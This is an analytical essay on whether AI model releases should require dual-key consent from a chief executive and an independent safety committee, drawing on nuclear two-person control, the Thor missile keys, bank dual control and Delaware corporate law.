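# Two-Person Rules and Dual-Key Consent for AI Model Releases: Chief Executive and Safety Committee

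## What a two-key rule for model releases would require

Dual-key consent requires two parties with separate duties to agree before an act can happen. Under such a rule, an AI company could release a new model only if both its chief executive and an independent safety committee approved. The idea descends from the two-person rule, which bars anyone from performing or having access to a critical act alone. A second qualified person must be present and able to detect an incorrect act. Armed forces apply that rule to nuclear weapons. Banks use a form called dual control, in which one employee enters a transaction and another approves it. Holders of digital assets use multi-signature authorization, which requires signatures from a set number of designated keys.

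A two-person rule is harder to apply to AI model releases than to launch orders. A second officer can check whether a launch order is authentic, but the chief executive and safety committee must judge whether a model is safe enough to release from incomplete evidence, and they may want different things.

### The release decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act identify such models partly by the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets those laws, follows the same approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, is based on what a model can do and has no computing threshold.

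Releasing a model means letting people use it, but who can use it and how they get access vary widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it the next day, but it can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have copied them. A company can also release a model to a limited group first. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave a model that finds and exploits security flaws to a small group of vetted customers and planned to widen access over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

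So a rule about "releases" has to specify which of these steps count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers agentic systems (models that act on their own over many steps) that stay inside the company, if they substantially advance what such systems can do, and changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them or publishing their weights. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover a company publishing the weights of a model it had sold access to for a year.

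Capability tests are one of the two main sources of evidence for a release decision. They measure how much harm a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. OpenAI's policy tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They run automated tests first, and the company decides in advance which scores count as warning signs. If more evidence seems necessary, slower work follows, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The company treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

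Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model hold up. If a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold, meaning that it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, the company must show before deployment that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the Critical threshold, where the threat is of a new kind, safeguards must be in place even during development. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how effective each protection is, and the remaining risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity for the first time.

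Outsiders can add evidence to the file. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The most ambitious addition would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. Safety cases are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as a goal and acknowledges that making them equally rigorous for AI is hard.

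Somebody has to read the reports and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because no number in them settles the matter. OpenAI's policy defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which can't be measured directly in a test. The person deciding can err by releasing a model that the company should have held back (a wrong release) or by holding back one that it should have released (a wrong refusal).

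### Who appoints whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default powers of their shareholders, boards and chief executives. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause. The board picks the chief executive, and the State of Delaware's guide to the statute describes hiring and firing executive officers as business decisions for the board.

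A board committee consists of one or more directors to whom the board delegates some of its powers by resolution. Within the limits of that resolution, the committee can act as the board would, except that it cannot amend the bylaws. The board can ordinarily take those powers back with a later resolution. A panel of outside experts who are not directors cannot be a committee in this sense and would have to get its power from the charter or a contract.

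By default, a quorum is a majority of the committee's members, and a decision needs the votes of a majority of those present. In a committee of four, three must attend, and two of those three can approve a release. Without a meeting, the committee can act only if every member consents in writing.

The same board appoints the chief executive and the safety committee, who would hold the two keys, and can replace either. The chief executive often sits on that board, so a safety committee whose members are independent of management can still depend for its existence on a board where management has a vote.

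### Consent, veto, advice and reversal

Under a two-key rule, the company may release a frontier model only if the two key holders, the chief executive and the safety committee, have each consented to that release. To consent, a key holder must actively approve the release.

A two-key rule is easily confused with three other arrangements. In the first, the committee only gives advice, as when OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. In the second, the committee can veto a release that would otherwise proceed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes something close to this, in which the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. In the third, the board can reverse management's decision, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule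 CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

| Arrangement | Committee says yes | Committee says no | Committee says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chief executive decides | Chief executive decides, and may release anyway | Chief executive decides |
| Veto | Release proceeds if the chief executive wants it | Release stops | Release proceeds if the chief executive wants it |
| Board reversal | Chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it | Chief executive may release unless the board steps in | Chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it |
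| Dual-key consent | Release proceeds if the chief executive also consents | Release stops | Release stops |

The choice of arrangement matters mainly when the committee refuses a release. Under a veto or a consent rule, the refusal stops the release. Under board reversal, the committee's members still have to persuade the other directors in time, because a reversal has little effect once the company has published the weights.

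A veto and a consent requirement have different effects only when the committee does not act. Suppose testing ends on Monday, the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday, and the committee cannot assemble a quorum until the following week. The launch goes ahead on Thursday if the committee only has a veto, but must wait if the committee's consent is required.

A committee with only a veto must find out that a release is coming, obtain the reports, understand them and agree on an objection before the launch date, which management sets. Executives who want to avoid an objection can send the reports late. Under a consent rule, late reports delay the launch, so management has a strong reason to deliver them early and make them clear. However, the committee can then block a release by doing nothing. A member who fears blame for a disaster may prefer never to vote, leaving a useful model unreleased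 without anyone having given a reason. When a release would make the model's weights public, delay still seems the better error because published weights cannot be recalled. That argument is much weaker for a minor update to a model on the company's own servers.

The wording of a rule can also turn one arrangement into another without changing its name. If both key holders must consent, but two weeks of silence from the committee counts as consent, the committee has a veto that expires after two weeks. If the committee has only a veto, but no release can go ahead until it finishes its review, its power is close to a right of consent. The strength of a power to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed" depends on who decides whether they have been. If the committee decides, it can hold the model back indefinitely, but if management decides, the committee's role is advisory and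 the release waits only until management is satisfied.

### What the chief executive's key adds

Giving the chief executive a key may seem unnecessary. Chief executives run the staff who would carry out a release, so they can normally withhold it anyway. A rule that required only the committee's consent would seem to leave the public just as safe.

One reply is that a key would also let the chief executive withstand the board. Suppose a competitor has just launched a stronger model and the directors want to match it, but the chief executive distrusts the test results. Ordinarily the directors win, because the chief executive works under their direction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the board to "reverse a decision" and does not limit this to decisions to release, so on a plain reading the board could also reverse a refusal. If the chief executive held a key, the board could not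 override the refusal.

How much protection the chief executive's key provides depends on how it was created. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts management under the board unless the charter provides otherwise, so the board can revoke a key it created by resolution by passing another resolution. A charter provision would be harder to undo, but the directors could still dismiss the chief executive and appoint someone willing to consent. Dismissal is slower and much more public than an instruction, which provides some protection, but less than the word "key" suggests.

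The other reply is that a named person signs for the decision. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the chief executive or "a person designated by them" accept the remaining risk. The company was rewriting that policy by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rule that aims to fix responsibility would have to forbid the chief executive from delegating the decision in this way. The signature matters partly because the law gives committee members a protection that it doesn't give the chief executive. Under section 141(e), directors and members of board committees are fully protected when they rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, but officers acting as officers are not covered. So if staff produce a misleading Safeguards Report and the committee believes it, its members have a defense under this provision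 that the chief executive, as an officer, does not.

Neither reply makes the chief executive's key as important as the committee's. The power to resist the board matters only when directors are more eager to release than the chief executive, which is probably rare. The signature matters mainly after something has gone wrong.

### Two reasons to want a second person

People want a second approval for two different reasons, and the design of the rule depends on which one applies. The simpler reason is to catch an error or an unauthorized act. OpenAI's security controls include multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure, so that one engineer's mistake does not take effect unseen. Its governance framework lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased model weights, where the worry is theft. Everyone honest wants the same outcome in these cases, so the second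 approver can be any qualified colleague with a clear view of the facts.

The other reason is to protect a second interest. In corporate law, for example, when a controlling stockholder buys out the other owners to take a company private, the buyer wants a low price and the sellers want a high one. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, the deal is protected from certain lawsuits if it wins approval from both a committee of disinterested directors with the power to reject it and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders. A deal without both approvals can still go ahead, but its makers may have to defend its fairness in court. The approvals guard against the controlling stockholder's conflict of interest rather than mistakes in the stockholder's judgment.

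A model release calls for both kinds of protection. A test may contain a flaw that a second reader would notice. The company also earns money from a release, while much of any harm would fall on people outside it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a site critical of OpenAI's restructuring, puts great weight on a concession OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In safety and security decisions, its directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The concession is an attempt to make the interests of people outside the company part of the directors' duties.

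The two purposes, catching technical errors and guarding a second interest, favor different people. The best person to catch a technical error works close to the model, talks to the engineers every day and probably holds shares in the company. The best guardian of a second interest has none of those ties and therefore knows less. Engadget reported that OpenAI's original safety committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the committee that replaced it in September 2024 did not. Altman could have spotted a weak test as well as another member might, but he could not have offered a view independent of the chief executive's. Under a two-key rule, he would have held one key as chief executive and shared control of the other as a committee member.

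Giving two key holders separate duties guarantees little by itself. Either may be captured, coming to serve the interest of the other, or of an outsider, instead of its own duty. A committee whose members need the chief executive's support to keep their seats is an obvious risk. The two may also collude, agreeing openly or tacitly to approve what their duties forbid, perhaps because both stand to gain from a funding round that depends on the launch. In either case the company ends up with two valid signatures, which an outsider cannot easily tell from honest agreement. The key holders may also deadlock, if one consents, the other does not, and no procedure settles the matter. The model then stays unreleased, whether or not it is safe, unless the rule gives a third body an override.

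## Nuclear weapons: two-person control and dual keys

Armed forces have used second approvals both to catch errors and to protect a second party's interests. In the US military, people work on nuclear weapons in pairs so that each can catch the other's mistakes or sabotage. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States and Britain each held a key to the same missiles on British soil because each government wanted a say in whether anyone fired them. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because both put two officers beside two keys.

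### Two people who can catch each other

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) bars anyone from having the chance to tamper alone with a nuclear weapon, a system that carries one, or a critical component. ("Surety" is the military's word for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control.) The rule applies in "no-lone zones", which the Air Force marks only on the inside, presumably so that intruders can't use the signs to find them.

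A team needs at least two people. Each member must know the safety requirements of the task, have completed the training, and have been assigned to that job. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly. A member who sees one must stop it at once and report it.

The ability to detect a wrong action matters most. If a guard watching a technician rewire part of a missile can't tell a correct connection from a wrong one, the guard provides no check on the technician. For the same reason, an unqualified visitor may enter a no-lone zone only with two escorts who understand the visitor's task. The person controlling the entrance also can't count as the partner of someone working inside.

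Under Air Force rules, a violation occurs whenever a lone person has the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. Personnel must report every such case, and investigators don't have to prove what the person did while alone. A technician who steps briefly out of sight has not broken the rule if there was nothing within reach to damage.

Exceptions to the two-person rule are narrow. They may be allowed by the safety rules for a particular weapon system, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. An exercise does not count as an emergency. During some maintenance at launch sites, one qualified person may watch a door alone if two combination locks secure the entrance and no individual learns both combinations, so that nobody can unlock it alone.

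In 2013 the U.S. Air Force described the aim of two-person control as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act. In the current instruction, the aim is to minimize and detect opportunities to do so. The newer wording is weaker but more accurate, since two people can both miss something or collude.

### Screening the people

Because two dishonest people can defeat the rule, the military also screens everyone who might form a team. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), screeners interview each candidate and examine their medical, dental and personnel records and the results of a security investigation. A certifying official then continues to monitor how people behave on and off duty, and those in the program must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The official can suspend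 someone from nuclear duties at once, but permanent removal requires a more senior official's approval. Removal is mandatory for some findings, such as drug trafficking, and when the certifying official loses confidence in the person.

The department also sorts jobs by the damage their holders could do. The most sensitive, which it labels "critical," include those that combine access to a weapon with technical knowledge, defined as enough skill to interfere with the weapon in a way that normal monitoring might not reveal. The colleague most likely to catch an expert saboteur is therefore another expert, who could commit the same sabotage. Screening doesn't remove that difficulty, but it makes a pair less likely to consist of two disloyal people. The Air Force also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team.

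The two people do not have to be independent of each other. They can be friends, serve in the same unit and answer to the same commander, who decides whether both are fit for duty. This is acceptable because the pair's only job is to catch errors and sabotage.

### How a missile crew launches

The same rule governs the firing of a Minuteman III, the land-based ballistic missile in the US arsenal. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces a launch order from the President to the missile. The President proves his identity to a military command center with a code printed on a card called the "biscuit," and gives the order. The center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the missiles. Sending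 the message could take as little as a minute.

Launch crews of two officers wait in underground bunkers. When a launch order arrives, they take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the order. If the codes match, the order is authentic. The officers then enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their launch keys together. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

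The two officers in a launch bunker cannot launch missiles by themselves, even if both go rogue. Five such crews serve each squadron of fifty missiles. A crew casts one vote when it turns its keys, and a launch requires two votes.

The voting system also stops a few officers from blocking a genuine order. Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead. This is true if the six make up three complete crews, since the other two crews supply the votes. Refusals would have more effect if they were spread across the bunkers. Each crew needs both its officers to vote, so four refusals, one in each of four crews, would leave only one vote.

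The designers thus set the threshold to balance the risk of an unauthorized launch against the risk of failing to launch on a valid order. By contrast, when a model release requires both consents, one mistaken refusal is enough to stop it.

### The President has no second key

The crew's checks, such as matching codes, can establish that an order is genuine but not whether it is wise or even legal. Officers in a bunker have effectively no information about why the President gave the order or whether an attack is under way, and they presume that an order from competent authority is lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president, which the checks he was learning could not tell him. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

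The US President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Senior officers act as an advisory committee, in the terms used earlier for AI companies. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

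The main argument for this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about thirty minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack and carrying out a response would take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide.

Sole authority was arguably itself a safeguard. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that President Truman took the decision into his own hands at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. Like the two-person concept, sole authority guards against unauthorized launches. Dumbacher argues that reformers' concern has since shifted from such launches to an unwise first strike, and a rule that makes subordinates faithfully carry out the President's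 orders does not protect against that.

The officers between the President and the launch crew provide some protection. They must refuse an illegal order, and those at the command center know far more about the situation than the crew does. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike with no crisis under way, these officers would ask why and bring in senior advisers. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. How well this would work depends on the nerve of a few people, and a president could argue much more easily in wartime that a strike was lawful.

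Officials have occasionally tried to add a second key through verbal instructions. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to seek approval from him or the Secretary of State if Nixon ordered a launch. During the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if they received a nuclear order. Subordinates would have had no duty to follow either instruction, and a president could have bypassed either man to avoid an objection.

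### Proposals to give the President a partner

Members of Congress have tried to create such a check by law. One bill from 2025 would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Another would require the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle is sceptical of two-person control at this level. The Secretary of Defense, the usual candidate for the second key, is a weak check because he or she owes the job to the President. In a crisis, the second official might also be dead, out of reach or opposed to the order, which could leave the country unable to answer an attack. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander in chief would probably be unconstitutional.

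Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, would require certifications from the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General except "under conditions of enemy attack," when there may not be time to get them. But someone would have to decide, perhaps in minutes, whether those conditions exist. Knight-Boyle worries that an argument over the exception could delay the order or confuse the people carrying it out.

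Most of these objections are weaker when applied to AI models. A company can usually wait until a committee member is reachable, because it isn't responding to an incoming missile. A disagreement may cost the company revenue and deprive customers of a useful product, but it doesn't leave a country undefended. The constitutional objection doesn't apply. The objection about appointments still does, as does the difficulty with exceptions. If a company could skip the second consent for "urgent" releases, management would have a reason to call a release urgent whenever a rival launched something.

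### Thor: a key for each government

The Thor ballistic missiles that the United States sent to Britain from August 1958 had a real second key. With a range of up to 2,300 miles, they could reach targets in the Soviet Union from eastern England. Britain received sixty, and twenty Royal Air Force squadrons operated three each. British crews manned the missiles and American personnel maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*.

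The launch controls reflected the same division. The British officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The missile could not launch without the British key, and if it launched without the American key, its warhead could not explode.

Like a Minuteman crew, the two officers at a Thor site didn't decide whether to go to war. Each carried out a government's decision, but the Thor officers answered to different governments, with separate voters, territory and risks. Britain stood to suffer retaliation for any launch from its soil. The United States wanted to keep custody of its warheads, and American law required it to. Either government might have refused for reasons the other thought mistaken, and no authentication code could have shown which was right.

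The historical study *A matter of joint decision* traces the agreement behind the keys, the Murphy–Dean Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Dwight Eisenhower concluded in June 1958. The agreement set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces armed with American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed it. Britain could physically prevent a Thor launch if the promised consultation failed, but it had only the promise for American bombers flying from British bases.

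Holding a key also gives only limited influence. Twigg and Scott (2000) used newly released archives and the testimony of RAF officers to study the Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The missiles were at a high state of readiness throughout. Macmillan was inclined to use them diplomatically to prevent escalation, but they played no diplomatic role. His government could have stopped a Thor launch, but its key gave it no control over how Washington handled the crisis. A safety committee that can refuse a release may likewise have little influence over what the company trains, how fast it trains it, or what it tells investors about the launch date.

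In 1983 the United States began stationing cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. American crews operated them, and Britain had no key. Critics, including the Social Democratic leader David Owen, wanted one, arguing that a weapon ready to fire at short notice leaves little time for consultation. Margaret Thatcher's government replied that the long-standing understanding about joint decisions was sufficient, and that dual control would have required Britain to buy the missiles.

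The government's answer was reasonable so long as Washington kept its word, and nothing suggests that it meant to break it. But the critics had identified the case that matters: when the partners disagree and time is short, the party that controls the weapon can act first and explain afterwards. An AI company that promises to "consult" its safety committee gives it only the kind of assurance Britain had at Greenham Common, while a rule requiring the committee's consent gives it the kind of veto Britain had over the Thor missiles.

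Joint arrangements of this kind still exist on a smaller scale. At allied bases that store American weapons, the U.S. Air Force lets foreign personnel serve on two-person teams if their own country screens them to an equivalent standard. Where a host-nation pilot is the only person vouching for entry, an American must remain present to keep the weapons in U.S. custody until an authorized release. The United Nations and NATO later tried a dual key for air strikes in Bosnia, but it was much less successful.

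### When the checks failed

No one is known to have launched an American nuclear weapon without authority. U.S. Air Force doctrine combines the two-person concept with other measures, including coded locks and personnel screening. It is therefore hard to tell how much the two-person concept has contributed, and the known failures are easier to learn from.

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles due for retirement. None of the missiles should have carried nuclear warheads, but six did. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day, and sat there for hours before anyone noticed the warheads. The weapons were out of proper control for about thirty-six hours.

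Several groups were supposed to check the missiles and should have caught the mistake, but each relied on the others having looked. The Air Force's investigation found that the people who took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them had skipped required checks. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those had no warheads. Investigators concluded that both bases had become less strict about following weapons-handling standards.

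The incident also showed that people can apply the two-person concept only if they recognize that they are handling nuclear weapons. Nobody involved believed they were, and better vigilance during the flight would not have fixed this weakness. A rule about model releases has the same weakness. If managers describe a launch as a "preview" or an update, and no one outside the team questions the label, nobody will seek the required second consent.

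In 2013 it became public that the Air Force had disciplined missile officers for leaving a bunker's blast door open while one crew member slept, which was against the rules. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests by sharing answers. Investigators eventually implicated about ninety people. They partly blamed a culture in which commanders treated perfect scores as a requirement for promotion, although the passing mark was lower.

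These officers had all passed the reliability screening, and the program obliged them to report one another, but too many of them had an interest in keeping the cheating secret. The scandal shows that people whose job is to watch each other can come to protect each other, especially when they face the same pressure from above. It would be wrong to treat it as a near miss, because nothing in the cheating suggests that the officers would have launched a missile without an order.

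### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe, for example by adding new sources of failure. More guards at a nuclear site provide more protection against an outside attack, but any of them could be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in a thousand is disloyal, the chance of having a traitor is about 1 percent in a force of ten and about 10 percent in a force of a hundred. Past some point, adding guards could make the site less secure.

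People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else is checking. Sagan calls this social shirking, and Minot fits that description well. Or the organization may offset the added safety by taking larger risks, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

Some parts of Sagan's argument apply to a consent rule better than others. The insider problem is mostly about access. Adding a second key holder who can't release a model alone does not add another person who could release it wrongly, though a committee with access to the model's weights would add people who could leak them. Changes in behavior are the greater danger. A chief executive might sign more readily because the committee will catch anything serious, and the committee might assume that the company's own testers have already done so. Each would then be less careful than a single decision-maker who knew no one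 else would look.

A second check can still help. Two people will catch more errors than one if they examine the evidence separately and each takes as much care as they would alone. Sagan argues that an organization can't assume people will keep doing this once they are paired, and how often they do has to be measured.

### What a release decision can borrow

The launch crew is a poor model for a release decision. Two competent officers with the same message and the same card should reach the same answer, and if they disagree, one of them has made a mistake that a third officer could find. The chief executive and the safety committee could disagree without either having misread anything, and training them to be more alert won't resolve that disagreement.

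The crew's methods do suit the narrower steps around the release decision. Two engineers can confirm that the model about to go live is the version the testers examined and that the promised safeguards are switched on. Those are checks against a fixed standard, and the Air Force's main requirement, that the second person be able to recognize an error, applies to them directly.

The decision itself is closer to Thor, in which two parties with different interests could each withhold consent without having to prove the other wrong. But each Thor key was secure because its holder's authority came from a separate government, so Washington could not dismiss the British prime minister and London could not replace the American officer with a more agreeable one. In an AI company, the chief executive and the safety committee both get their authority from the same board, which could replace either of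 them.

Thor's British consent requirement was also enforced by hardware. If an American commander had decided that British consent was unnecessary, the missile would still have needed the British key. A safety committee whose power exists only in a policy document depends on engineers, who work for the chief executive, refusing to release a model without the committee's consent.

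## Bank dual control and multi-signature authorization

Banks have long built dual control into their payment systems, where software can hold an order until a second employee approves it. A clerk then cannot make the payment alone, much as an American officer at a Thor site could not launch without the British key. Holders of digital assets go further with multi-signature authorization, where the software that controls the assets rejects any transfer without enough signatures. Both methods have failed publicly, with known losses, so we can learn more from them than from nuclear weapons about how second approvals fail.

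### A payment from entry to reconciliation

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004) sets out how a bank should send a large payment. US regulators use the council (FFIEC) to agree on standards for examining banks. The FDIC (2024), the federal agency that insures bank deposits, still lists the booklet as a reference for examiners who review wire payments.

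Suppose a company asks its bank to wire $2 million to the seller of a warehouse. The bank must first establish that the request is genuine. If it came by telephone, an employee calls back someone the company has authorized to send money. The bank also records calls that start a payment and keeps the recordings for at least 30 days. Comparing a signature with a list is not enough, because US payment law does not treat that alone as a security procedure. The FDIC also thinks it prudent for customers' authorization lists to limit how much any one person may transfer.

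An operator in the bank's wire room then types in the order. Before it leaves the bank, an independent employee at a second terminal checks that the details are accurate and that someone with authority asked for the payment. This employee needs to see the customer's original request as well as the operator's screen. Without the request, the employee can catch an implausible payment but not a plausible one to the wrong account.

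The bank should release the order to the Federal Reserve for processing only after the second check, because a large payment is hard to recover. *Payment Systems*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that such a payment can't be canceled once it reaches final settlement. The bank can still ask the recipient to return the money.

The last step is reconciliation, in which staff compare the payments that went out with the bank's records and accounts. Each message carries a sequence number, so a gap in the numbers points to a missing record. Staff who originate payments should not reconcile them, because they could hide a false entry. Reconciliation comes too late to stop a payment, but it may find a mistake while the money might still be recovered. An AI company could similarly check after a launch that the model its customers are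 using is the one the key holders approved.

The FFIEC expects banks to enter and verify standing instructions for recurring payments as carefully as a single wire transfer, protect them against unauthorized changes, and review them periodically. Standing consent to "minor updates" of an AI model would need the same treatment, because a series of small changes can add up to a model that nobody approved.

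Small banks may have too few people to separate every duty. The FFIEC suggests that they rotate staff through the jobs and have an officer review certain payments. The FFIEC's *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures* give examiners further checks on whether a bank's internal controls over large payments are effective. A rule on AI releases set by a company's own policy has no outside examiner unless the company or a law provides one.

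### What bank examiners mean by dual control

Bank examiners apply the term "dual control" to guarding physical items as well as to approving payments. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its examination manual, defines it as a procedure in which two or more people are "equally accountable for the physical protection of items or records." Two employees might each hold one of the keys to a vault or know half of a combination. Banks should protect items such as reserve cash, collateral, blank official checks and spare keys this way.

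The FDIC explains that if both people guard their keys carefully, only collusion can get around dual control. That is true of a vault, though bribery experiments have raised doubts about how much harder it is to corrupt two approvers than one. The claim is less true of payments, because an honest second approver can miss an error or be deceived by a screen showing false information.

The FDIC covers transaction approval under a different heading, segregation of duties, which means that nobody should control a transaction from start to finish. A loan officer, for example, should perform only one of three tasks: making a loan, paying out the money, or accepting repayments. An officer who did all three could lend to an invented borrower and then fake the repayments. Unlike two people opening a vault together, two people handling a loan do different tasks at different times, so each sees the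 other's work.

Tellers' cash drawers follow the opposite rule. The FDIC wants each teller to have sole access to one drawer, because if two tellers share a drawer and money goes missing, the bank can't tell which of them is responsible. Two people with shared access check each other only if neither can act alone. Colleagues who share their passwords lose that check, because either can then use both passwords. A safety committee would have the same problem if its chair and deputy chair could each sign for it without telling the other.

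As a precaution against people who have found a way around the controls, the FDIC recommends that every bank officer and employee stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. An embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and answer awkward questions, and a stand-in may notice what is wrong. The benefit largely disappears if nobody does the absent person's job. Banks may also rotate staff between jobs, preferably without advance notice. Both measures can expose two colleagues who cover for each other, which a second signature from one of the pair can't do.

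Software can enforce many of these controls. It can freeze an account until a second person approves a transaction, require two people to change important data, and report each exception to someone who had no part in it. The FDIC generally considers well-designed automated controls better than manual ones. But they give power to whoever runs the software, so technical staff should not initiate and process transactions, and the FFIEC wants independent employees to monitor what system administrators do. At an AI company, an engineer who can change the permissions on the deployment system may be able to release a model without either key.

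Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces the US government security standard on dual authorization, another name for two-person control. The standard doesn't require a second approval when an immediate response is necessary to protect the public or the environment. At an AI company, the same exception would let one person withdraw a dangerous model immediately, while releasing a model would still require two people.

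### Four eyes at the top of a bank

European banking law applies a similar idea to the people who run a bank. Under Article 13(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), supervisors may authorize a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. Bankers call this the four-eyes principle. It keeps a bank from depending on one person's knowledge and honesty. But Article 13(1) doesn't require both people to sign every loan or payment, so two directors could divide the work and rarely review the same decision.

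A group of French regional banks wanted their board chairs to count toward the requirement as people who direct the business. The European Central Bank refused, and the EU General Court ruled against the banks in *Judgment of the General Court* (2018). The same directive bars the chair of a bank's supervisory body from also being its chief executive unless the authorities expressly allow it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU General Court Considers Meaning of Effective Director Under CRD IV Directive*, the judges thought supervision could suffer even if a chair helped direct the business without the title of chief executive.

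European law therefore requires two safeguards: two managers, so that nobody runs the bank alone, and an overseer who isn't one of them. An AI company that required signatures from its chief executive and its chief technology officer would have only the first, because both officers would be managing the business whose releases they approved. A safety committee provides the second, as long as its members don't help run the launches they review.

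### Choice Escrow declines dual control

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a small Missouri company, held money for property buyers and wired it to the sellers when sales closed. In 2010 it lost $440,000 after declining to require a second approval for its wire transfers. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the company or its bank should bear the loss.

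BancorpSouth offered its online customers four protections: individual passwords, software that recognized a user's computer, daily limits on transfers, and dual control. Under dual control, one user's order waited in a separate queue until a second user logged in with a different password and approved it. Choice declined the daily limits and dual control, and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of letting a single user send money.

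In November 2009 Choice heard about an email scam in which thieves stole passwords and wired money abroad. Jim Payne, Choice's director of business development, asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank couldn't block only those, but it recommended dual control, explaining that a hacker with one user's details couldn't then send a wire. Payne declined again because one of his colleagues was often alone in the office, and he wrote that the arrangement would be hard "unless we all shared pass words." The following March, someone used one employee's stolen details to send 440,000 dollars to Cyprus.

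Under the law that applied, a bank normally bears the loss when it pays out on a forged order. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer also bears the loss if it declined a reasonable procedure in writing and agreed to be bound by orders sent under a weaker one. The court found that dual control was reasonable for Choice and that Choice had knowingly refused it, so Choice bore the loss. The court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

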